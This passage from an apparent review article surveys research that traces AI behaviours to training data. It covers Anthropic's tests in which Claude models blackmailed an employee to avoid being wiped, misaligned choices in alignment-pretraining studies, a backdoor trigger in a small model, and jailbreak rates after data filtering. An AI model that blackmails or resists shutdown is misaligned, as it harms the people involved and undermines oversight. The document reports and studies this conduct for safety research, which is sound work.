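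It is hard to say why the human-written pages failed. Incoherence may partly explain Llama's results, because only coherent replies can count as misaligned and more than half of Llama's replies were incoherent at every setting. But Gemma 3 stayed coherent at the gentlest setting, and less than 1% of its replies were misaligned. The pages did affect the models internally. Fine-tuning on the top thousand raw pages for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not make the models reliably misaligned.

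The experiment tests whether fine-tuning on the pages is enough to cause misalignment. A page that doesn't cause it this way could still have helped form the persona in pretraining. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. If so, more stories about villains would add little, while harmful answers in the assistant's own voice would link the persona to that role. Finding out where the persona came from would require adding or removing such pages during pretraining, which was beyond the researchers' budget.

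### Blackmail in tests

Anthropic had a more pressing case to explain. In 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one scenario, an AI with access to company email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle stopped. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

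- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behavior.
- The behavior had spread from the training meant to improve Claude's abilities.
- Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

Researchers think a gap in safety training was largely responsible for Claude's misbehavior in the tests. Its safety data at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own. It also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude and left the model's ideas about other AIs mostly unchanged.

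Better safety data improved the model's behavior, as did documents about well-behaved AIs added before fine-tuning. When Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, behavior improved further, and it also improved in a model that had received neither kind of training. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning had not caused the blackmail. However, this run used only tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the rest of Claude 4's training. A stronger test would leave out parts of the original training one at a time, but they report no such experiment.

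Their work on safety data is more informative about resemblance. They began with the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of scenarios much like the tests and train Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. In a second version, extra instructions led the assistant to reason about its ethics and values as it declined to misbehave. The researchers deleted these instructions before training. A third data set contained no temptations for the AI at all. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

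| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain near-copies of the blackmail scenario had little effect, although each showed the right action in almost the same situation. A search for training data similar to the scenario would still rank the near-copies first. The advice dialogues matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text and gave the best overall score on a broader test of misaligned behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude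 Opus 4.5.

The advice seems to have worked mainly because of the quality of its reasoning, not because it was unlike the tests. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, no better than with plain near-copies. An embedding search would be poorly suited to judging the quality of reasoning, since good and bad advice about the same dilemma share most of their subject matter.

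### What better stories can prove

Kutasov and colleagues also write that the model "most likely" learned its ideas about AIs from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly. Anthropic was less cautious in its public statements. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributed the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

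The supporting experiments added text but never removed any. The researchers generated stories in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, but the stories weren't designed to target blackmail or the other tests. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly lowered the rate of misbehavior. A larger collection, which also included documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the later stories just showed an AI staying calm and setting boundaries in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which qualities of the stories matter and say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

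We can use a least-squares fit to see why a successful addition does not identify the original cause. In the earlier three-point example, the prediction at the query $(1,0)$ is 2, and removing point A, which matches the query exactly, lowers it to 0. Adding a new point at $(1,0)$ with the value 0 lowers the prediction to 1.2. Now suppose that the training data consist of only two points:

- $x=(1,1)$, $y=4$
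- $x=(0,1)$, $y=2$

The prediction at $(1,0)$ is again 2, although neither point matches the query. Adding the same new point lowers the prediction to 0.67. The remedy works in both cases, so we can't tell from its success whether the original data contained anything like A.

Stories about kind AIs could improve a model whether it had learned to blackmail from science fiction, thrillers about people, or news reports. To show that science fiction was responsible, someone would have to train a model without it and find that the model blackmails less. Anthropic's experiments are stronger evidence that such stories help than that science fiction caused the blackmail.

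### A habit that began with a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious habit, its models' use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors, to a cause that was not a text. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and the creatures appeared even more often in GPT-5.4. An auditor who went by resemblance might have searched the pretraining data for fantasy novels and role-playing games.

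OpenAI looked instead at where the goblins appeared. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly. The published part of the Nerdy prompt calls for playful language but mentions no creatures.

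During reinforcement learning, a reward signal encouraged replies that suited the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared replies to the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies that contained neither. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward tended to be higher for replies with one of these words. A search of the training text would not have found this cause, because the reward signal was not part of that text.

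The reward applied only to Nerdy replies, but goblins also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in replies without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's replies, some of those replies became fine-tuning examples, and training on them made goblins even more common.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These examples matched the behavior and probably helped sustain it, but the behavior had also produced them. An auditor who stopped there would have deleted the examples and left in place the reward that led to more of them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the creature words.

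The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but indirect. OpenAI does not describe models trained with and without the reward, or give figures for a model trained after the repair. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this only changed which prompts the model received. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, so by then the habit did not depend on the prompt.

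### Pretraining without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came close to running the experiment needed to test the science fiction explanation. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a word list to remove such text. The list flagged any document that contained a name such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", a technical term such as "large language model", or a word like "robot" together with a word like "kills". This flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other text.

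Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents, in formats such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, described an AI in a high-stakes situation and explained its choice. The AI always behaved well in one model's documents and always behaved badly in the other's.

To test the models, the researchers told each one that it was an AI and gave it a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, for example, it was designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

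| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Removed, then well-behaved AIs added | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Removing text about AI from the pretraining data lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This experiment is the best evidence that a search by subject can find where a persona came from. An auditor who saw the unfiltered model misbehave in the role of an AI and suspected text about AIs would have been right about a substantial part of the cause.

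Adding documents about well-behaved AIs did far more than removing text, with reductions of about 36 and 34 points. Combining the two worked slightly better, but the benefit of also filtering largely disappeared after further training. Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may gain more by including good examples than by trying to delete every bad one. They suggest that removing all text about AI leaves a model without examples of an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which the added documents often provide.

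As with Anthropic's stories, the success of adding documents does not show what caused the original behavior. The added documents also had an advantage over removing documents, because the researchers wrote them around the situations in the test. More ordinary fiction, including versions of public-domain classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, reduced misaligned choices much less. Those stories had the right subject and attitude, but most of their words were about plot and scenery, and their situations were very different from those in the test.

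### What the removal does and does not pin down

The word list was too broad for the result to isolate the influence of stories about evil AIs. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common reasons a document was flagged, and much of the removed text dealt with software, biology or the military. Any of this might have contributed to the effect. Separating the possible causes would take more training runs, one with only the fiction removed and another with only the technical text removed. Each run would cost about 35,000 US dollars.

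The size of the effect is also uncertain. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they do not know how much the results would vary with the random seed. The unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an option because of its position. The researchers presented every question in both orders, which prevents this bias from favoring either answer but pushes the score toward 50%. A model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the unfiltered model's 44.7% may therefore reflect a preference for position rather than for misbehavior.

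Removing text about AI did not improve the model's character in general. On personality tests, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

Some of the results depend on when a document appears in training. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices on the matching questions from 44.7% to just 50.8% when they were present throughout training. Adding them only in a final stage of one billion tokens raised the rate to 73.5%.

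After fine-tuning the models on instructions and preferences, the researchers gave each model a prompt describing it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The unfiltered model made misaligned choices 33.5% of the time. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs at the end of pretraining did so 42.6% of the time, and the one trained on them throughout pretraining did so 20.9% of the time. The same kind of document therefore made the final model worse or better depending on when it was used. One possible reason is that a model with long exposure to bad behavior represents it more clearly, so later training can suppress it more easily.

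### Whether the effect carries over

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same synthetic documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on math, code and similar tasks, without any safety training.

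On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. On seven chat tests, the two models trained on extra documents usually performed about equally, and both did at least as well as the model without them. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

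OpenAI suggests that the documents made AI misbehavior more salient, whether the AIs in them behaved well or badly. If so, subject was a good guide to which documents mattered, but an auditor who judged them by their attitude toward AI would have got the direction of their effect wrong. Deleting only the negative texts would have removed some that helped.

Later training can also override documents that describe an AI's character. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AIs assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow a fairness charter even when another crew would be cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

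Then they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the lowest price over the charter. The rate fell to 13%, though in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. An auditor who asked the model about its principles and searched for their source would have found the 190 million tokens about the charter and missed the few examples that determined its decisions. Most of these results come from single training runs in one artificial setting, but the change is large, and the researchers found the same sensitivity in other models.

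The earlier documents still matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning and found that they could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Baines and colleagues likewise found that the documents had a strong influence as long as the fine-tuning did not determine the motive.

### Characters who are not AIs

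All of these experiments on text about AI assume that a model learns how to behave as an AI from descriptions of AIs. Some evidence supports this. For example, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a model trained on documents about kindness to animals became noticeably more compassionate when the documents described compassion as typical of AI assistants than when they did not mention AI.

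But training on text that never mentions AI can also change an assistant's persona. The documents in *Social Priors* (2026) describe how people treat one another. Models trained on descriptions of antisocial people treated their users as manipulative in 36% of test items, compared with 4% for models trained on text about misaligned AIs or on other negative text. In this case, a search for text about AI would have led to documents that did not cause the behavior.

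*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this in more detail with short stories in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In some stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper starts to give subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, only 100 of which included this change. When users insulted the resulting model, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. It never did so when users were polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

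Characters that resembled the assistant influenced it most. In one experiment, helpful characters in the training stories began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters began talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training on both kinds of story, the assistant copied the helpful characters about 50% of the time and the dismissive ones about 10%. When prompted to be dismissive, it copied the dismissive characters more.

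Here, similarity in temperament between a character and the assistant does predict influence. So does similarity in qualities that few people would think to check. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in which university appeared on objects such as their cups and sweatshirts. The assistant copied the habits of characters from universities like Stanford and Harvard 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters from less prestigious universities. The researchers conclude that the model represents its assistant as similar to people from elite universities, which an auditor could hardly have guessed from the assistant's replies.

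## Methods that look for causes, and how far to trust them

An auditor investigating an assistant's habits would probably not think to search the training data for university names on cups. Without a subject to search for, the auditor can still use signals from the model itself, such as its gradients or its internal representation of a trait, or ask a capable language model to judge what each example might teach. Each of these methods produces a ranking of the training data. To test a ranking, researchers remove the top examples, retrain the model, and check whether the behavior changes more than it does when they remove the same number of examples at random.

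### Asking about a trait instead of a reply

An influence function usually takes one reply as its query, so it also picks out training data that influenced words unrelated to the behavior. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues proposed Concept Influence, whose query is instead a direction inside the model that represents the behavior.

For character traits, such a direction is known as a persona vector. As a model's hidden state moves along it, a trait such as evil or sycophancy grows stronger. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a trait. If $v$ is the vector and $a(x)$ is the model's hidden state on a test text $x$, the inner product $v\cdot a(x)$ measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence uses this number as the behavior in the influence formula:

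$$I_v(z)\approx-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Kowal and colleagues rely mostly on older studies for their claim that ordinary influence functions often return surface matches. In one of those studies, BM25 beat attribution methods at fact tracing. Their own example is a single reply from a misaligned model, which answers a question about revenge and mentions identity checks and privacy. The most influential training examples for this reply clustered around legal terms, tax relief and food. When the query was an "evil" vector instead, the clusters were about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression. One reply can't show how common the problem is, so the retraining tests matter more.

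For these tests, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on four data sets: political opinions, programs, medical advice and solutions to school math problems. Half of the examples in each set were sound and half were flawed. A language model scored the fine-tuned models for evil and for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole set. For example, the full set of programs gave an evil score of about 1, while a small subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times as high. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets, but a method that needs less compute did better than Concept Influence for sycophancy on the opinions and the medical advice.

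### Cheap projections

Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about as long as an ordinary influence function, and this excludes the work of approximating the Hessian. Two shortcuts avoid gradients altogether. The first, called projection difference, compares the training answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway:

$$v\cdot a(x,y)-v\cdot a(x,y')$$

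The second, the vector filter, keeps only the first term. Kowal and colleagues derive both from Concept Influence by ignoring curvature and assuming that a change in the hidden state on one text carries over unchanged to another. Projection difference took 142 seconds, making it about 8 times faster, and the vector filter took 57 seconds, making it about 20 times faster.

The second term can change which answer ranks first. Suppose an answer about a war crime scores 4 on the "evil" vector, and the model's own answer would also score 4. Suppose also that a wrong solution to a math problem scores 1, and the model's own solution would score 0. The vector filter ranks the war crime answer first, although training on it would teach the model nothing new about evil. Projection difference subtracts the model's own score, which leaves 0 for the war crime answer and 1 for the math solution, so it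 ranks the math solution first.

The shortcuts worked well when the flawed data resembled the behavior, as with harmful medical advice and an evil persona. On the math mistakes, which look nothing like evil, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Projection difference worked better there, but it was less reliable than the gradient methods.

The methods that take more compute are not always better. Kowal and colleagues also tested all of the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers, and the vector filter, which takes the least compute, did best. Fine-tuning a base model on the whole collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same score for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8.

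About 2 to 3% of OpenAssistant is toxic. Openly toxic messages probably resemble the behavior closely, which would explain why such a simple filter was enough. The evil scores were also so low that the methods had little room to differ. Still, the vector filter is a similarity search through the model's hidden states, with a trait as the query instead of a subject. Its success suggests choosing the right query can matter more than using gradients.

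All of these methods require someone to name the trait first. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this in a small experiment. They trained a tiny story-writing model to misbehave when given a certain trigger, then looked for internal features that had appeared only during that training. Using those features as the query, and no knowledge of the trigger or the misbehavior, they ranked the responsible examples near the top, with a score of 0.946 out of 1. It is unclear whether this would work on a large model that had learned many other things at the same time.

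### Gradient matching on a full fine-tuning set

In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues applied gradient matching to a fine-tuning set of realistic size. Their test of whether insecure code matches the harmful replies it causes gave an AUC of 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is chance. If two insecure programs score 5 and 3 and two secure ones score 4 and 1, the insecure program wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number.)

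If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these values mean that a filter deleting the higher-scoring half of all the programs would remove about 78% of the insecure ones for Mistral, but only 57% for Qwen.

The signal was also absent before the models became misaligned, when the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. A developer could not have used this test to foresee the problem before training. When the misaligned Qwen model was used to compare the programs with harmful replies written by Mistral, the AUC was 0.247. This is far worse than chance, so a filter based on that ranking would have deleted mostly secure code.

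Reddy and colleagues created SafeTulu by taking the instruction data set Tulu 3 and removing the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe replies. The table shows how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, succeeded against models trained on different versions of the data, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
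|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by an AI judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Of the three small models, Qwen had the largest reduction, 22% (from 47.7% to 37.0%). SafeTulu also did best against a second kind of jailbreak, though by smaller margins, and the models kept most of their abilities. These results are good evidence that the removed examples, as a group, had weakened the models' refusals, but they do not show which of the nearly 188,000 examples were responsible. Reddy and colleagues call their observations about failed software tools and arithmetic word problems only suggestive.

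The comparison with the AI judge is less informative than it looks. The judge rated how unsafe each example was from 0 to 5, and random draws broke any ties. Filtering by these ratings removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples from several very different sources, including math problems, coding tasks and tables. The judge probably gave nearly all of these examples the same score, so random draws decided which ones were removed. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 received a worse score than these examples, and roughly three quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random.

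Results at other removal rates support this reading. For Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best when it removed 10% of the data, which lowered the success rate to 35.0%. Gradient matching lowered it to 33.7% at the same removal rate and continued to improve up to 20%. Its advantage therefore seems to be that it can find harmful influence in examples that all look equally safe to a reader.

### When removal barely matters

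Jailbreak resistance may be an unusually favorable case. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) tested seven habits that a version of Olmo 3 showed after fine-tuning on about 25,000 examples. The habits included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee ranked the examples with an influence function, two methods based on hidden states, and an AI judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

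For most habits, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked highest for this habit did not make the model use such phrases less often. Filtering clearly reduced only one habit, refusal of harmful requests.

Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and most of the habits appeared anyway. They suspect the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona before fine-tuning, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work will bring the persona out. If so, a large share of the fine-tuning data is sufficient to produce each habit and no small part is necessary, so even a better attribution method would find no small set of responsible examples.

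The researchers checked their methods on a mixture with a known cause, 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed the half of the mixture that it ranked highest:

| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
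| Hidden states, change during fine-tuning | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Hidden states, trained classifier | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Here the AI judge was almost perfect and the influence function barely beat random choice, whereas in the SafeTulu experiment the influence function did better than the judge. The difference is probably due to the data. A careful reader can recognize risky financial advice, but most of the text removed from Tulu 3 looked harmless. The judges also had different instructions. Rosser and Lee told theirs to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that might encourage the behavior, while the judge for Tulu 3 only rated how unsafe the text was.

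The influence function removed slightly more of the risky advice than the first hidden-state method, but the retrained model gave twice as many misaligned replies. So the examples of risky advice were not all equally harmful, and counting how many a method finds is a poor substitute for retraining.

### Whether the estimates are at fault

Before Rosser and Lee's weak result for the influence function, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether each method's top-ranked example for a harmful reply was harmful. With 20 harmless examples in the mixture, three gradient-based methods were right more than 90% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, the same methods were right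 0.1% to 7.3% of the time. RepSim, which compares hidden states, was right about 98% of the time in both cases.

Kowal and colleagues' main tests of Concept Influence used data sets in which half the examples were flawed. A method that does well on such a mixture may fail when flawed examples are rare, as they usually are in practice.

However, in most of their tests, Li and colleagues assume that the examples which share a label with the output caused it, so a method can score well by picking similar examples. For a reply about insider trading, one gradient method's top-ranked example was a harmless list of ways to recycle paper, which Li and colleagues call an error. But He and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning the same model on harmless lists can greatly weaken its refusals, so the recycling list could have had a real effect. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, though, fine-tuning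 on harmless examples alone left the model safe, which makes it more likely that the ranking was wrong.

In one test they did retrain, fine-tuning models on only the examples each method selected and measuring their accuracy. RepSim's selections gave higher accuracy on classifying emotions and transforming sentences, and all the methods did about equally well on math. This is fair evidence against the estimates they tested, at least for tasks where the most useful examples are of the same type.

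Li and colleagues offer several reasons for the failures, the most convincing of which is damping. The methods add a small number $\lambda$ to the curvature so that the Hessian has an inverse. Suppose the curvature is 0.001 in one direction and 0.01 in another. The exact inverse multiplies the gradient by 1,000 in the first and by 100 in the second. With $\lambda=0.1$, these factors become 9.9 and 9.1, so the correction for curvature almost disappears. This would explain why methods with and without the Hessian gave such similar results.

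They also argue that influence functions measure changes in weights, which need not change behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful and on harmless examples moved its weights the same distance, but only the harmful examples made it comply with harmful requests. This objection is weaker, because the influence formula multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the behavior. The result therefore depends on direction as well as size, and changes of equal size can have different effects.

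The methods they tested predate both the use of EK-FAC in fine-tuning studies and the repairs that made gradient methods succeed on CATT. But Rosser and Lee used EK-FAC, so better curvature estimates alone do not solve the problem.

### Rewriting the answers

Perhaps the estimates find examples that matter, and deletion is a weak way to use them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, September 2026) tested this on abstention, a model's tendency to respond that it cannot answer a question. They used EK-FAC to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

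Across four models, deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses in the examples as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were substantially larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

Luo and colleagues also tried the method on refusal of harmful requests, using Olmo 2 7B. The table shows scores on one set of these requests, where higher means safer. Without intervention, the model scored 0.792.

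| Change to the examples | Predicted to promote refusal | Predicted to suppress refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples in the first column lowered the score by the same small amount as deleting those in the second, and deleting random examples lowered it more. If the influence estimates were accurate and the effects large enough to measure, the first deletion should have lowered the score and the second should have raised it. The choice of examples clearly mattered when the researchers rewrote answers to refuse. When they rewrote answers to comply, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the best selection, so most of that effect came from the new answers. The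 choice made more difference on some other sets of harmful requests. Rewriting answers to refuse also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Unsurprisingly, rewriting has a larger effect than deletion. In the three-point fit, reversing point A's value changed the prediction twice as much as removing the point. In a large data set, the remaining examples can also make up for a deleted one, whereas a rewritten answer counteracts them.

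Rewriting shows that an example is a good place to teach the model something new, which is useful for fixing a behavior. But an auditor needs to know what caused the behavior, and rewriting does not show that the original answer did. For example, an unanswerable question with an ordinary answer may have taught the model very little and still be an ideal place to insert "I don't know".

Rewriting can also fail. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents and report that the model used bold just as often afterwards, although the result may depend on which documents they edited.

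### Noise between training runs

An influence ranking can also change when only the order of the training data changes. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied volunteers who add material on animal welfare to Wikipedia. They fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then used MAGIC, which traces influence back through every step of training, to estimate each passage's effect on the model's loss on 80 queries about animal welfare. They repeated this with five random orderings of the data.

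In every run, the ten most influential passages all came from the volunteers. For general questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would give. The conclusion about the volunteers' passages as a group is therefore stable, but the rankings of individual passages were less stable. One passage about a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens was in the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others in only three.

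The usual check did not reveal this instability. In each run, Brazilek and colleagues tested the estimates by leaving out subsets of the passages, and the predicted and actual results had a rank correlation of 1.00. Each check used the same ordering as the estimate it was testing, so it showed that the method was accurate for that run, but not that another run would give the same ranking. An auditor should therefore see a document near the top of the ranking in several runs before naming it as the single cause.

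The researchers, who work with animal welfare organizations, present the study as evidence that such edits influence models. It is a weak test of influence against similarity because the random passages were about other subjects, so a search for "animal welfare" would have picked out the same 118 passages.

### Shortlisting by similarity, rescoring by influence

Influence estimates are too slow to run on a whole pretraining corpus for every query. Anders and colleagues propose a two-stage search, where BM25 quickly picks a shortlist and an influence function ranks it. At the speed of their influence estimates, scoring OLMo 2 32B's 3.2 billion training documents would take more than three years per query, while scoring a shortlist of 1,000 would take about 36 seconds.

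The second stage can remove irrelevant documents, such as the page on managing software projects that BM25 ranked third for a prompt about opening a locked door. But it can't recover documents that the first stage missed. With BM25's top thousand as the shortlist, even a perfect influence estimate would miss 72 of the hundred most influential documents in Anders and colleagues' data.

Auditors also most need influence estimates for the missing documents, because an ordinary search might have found a cause that shares the behavior's words or subject. Lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls, obsolete names for hawks and numbered lists of healthy snacks would never reach a shortlist for the behaviors they produce. The auditor would see a ranking of plausible documents, with no sign that the cause was missing.

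An embedding model or a persona vector could supply the shortlist instead of BM25. Either might find causes that share no words with the behavior, but each misses others, as the vector filter's failure on the math mistakes shows.

An auditor can also estimate how much a shortlist misses by scoring a random sample of the documents outside it. Suppose 99,000 documents are left out, and 2 of 1,000 sampled ones score higher than the hundredth document on the shortlist. Then about 200 of the omitted documents probably do, although an estimate based on two hits is very rough. Such a sample would reveal a large gap but would almost certainly miss a few decisive documents among billions.

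For fine-tuning data, a shortlist may not be necessary. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight graphics processors by using a small model and only its last four blocks of layers. At the same speed, 3.2 billion documents would take about 142 days. That is a long time but not impossible, and the stored gradients could be reused for later queries.

### What each kind of evidence supports

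Auditors will often be unable to retrain a model, so they should conclude only what their evidence supports. The table lists evidence of causal influence, roughly from most indirect to most direct.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The document resembles the behavior in subject, wording or embedding | The document is worth checking | Whether it had any effect |
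| The document states the fact that the model gave | The model had an opportunity to learn the fact there | Whether it learned the fact from this document or from others |
| One influence estimate ranks the document highly | A small change in the document's weight may change the behavior | Whether the estimate is accurate |
| The document ranks highly in several training runs | The ranking is not an accident of one run | Errors that affect every run |
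| One more training step on the document strengthens the behavior | The finished model is sensitive to the document | What the document contributed to the original training |
| Rewriting the selected answers changes the behavior more than rewriting random ones | These examples are good places to intervene | What the original answers taught |
| Training on the group produces the behavior, and training on a closely matched control group does not | The group is sufficient from that starting point, and the property that differs between the groups matters | Whether this model acquired the behavior that way |
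| Retraining without the group changes the behavior more than removing random data does | The group influenced the behavior under that training procedure | Which members of the group mattered, and why |
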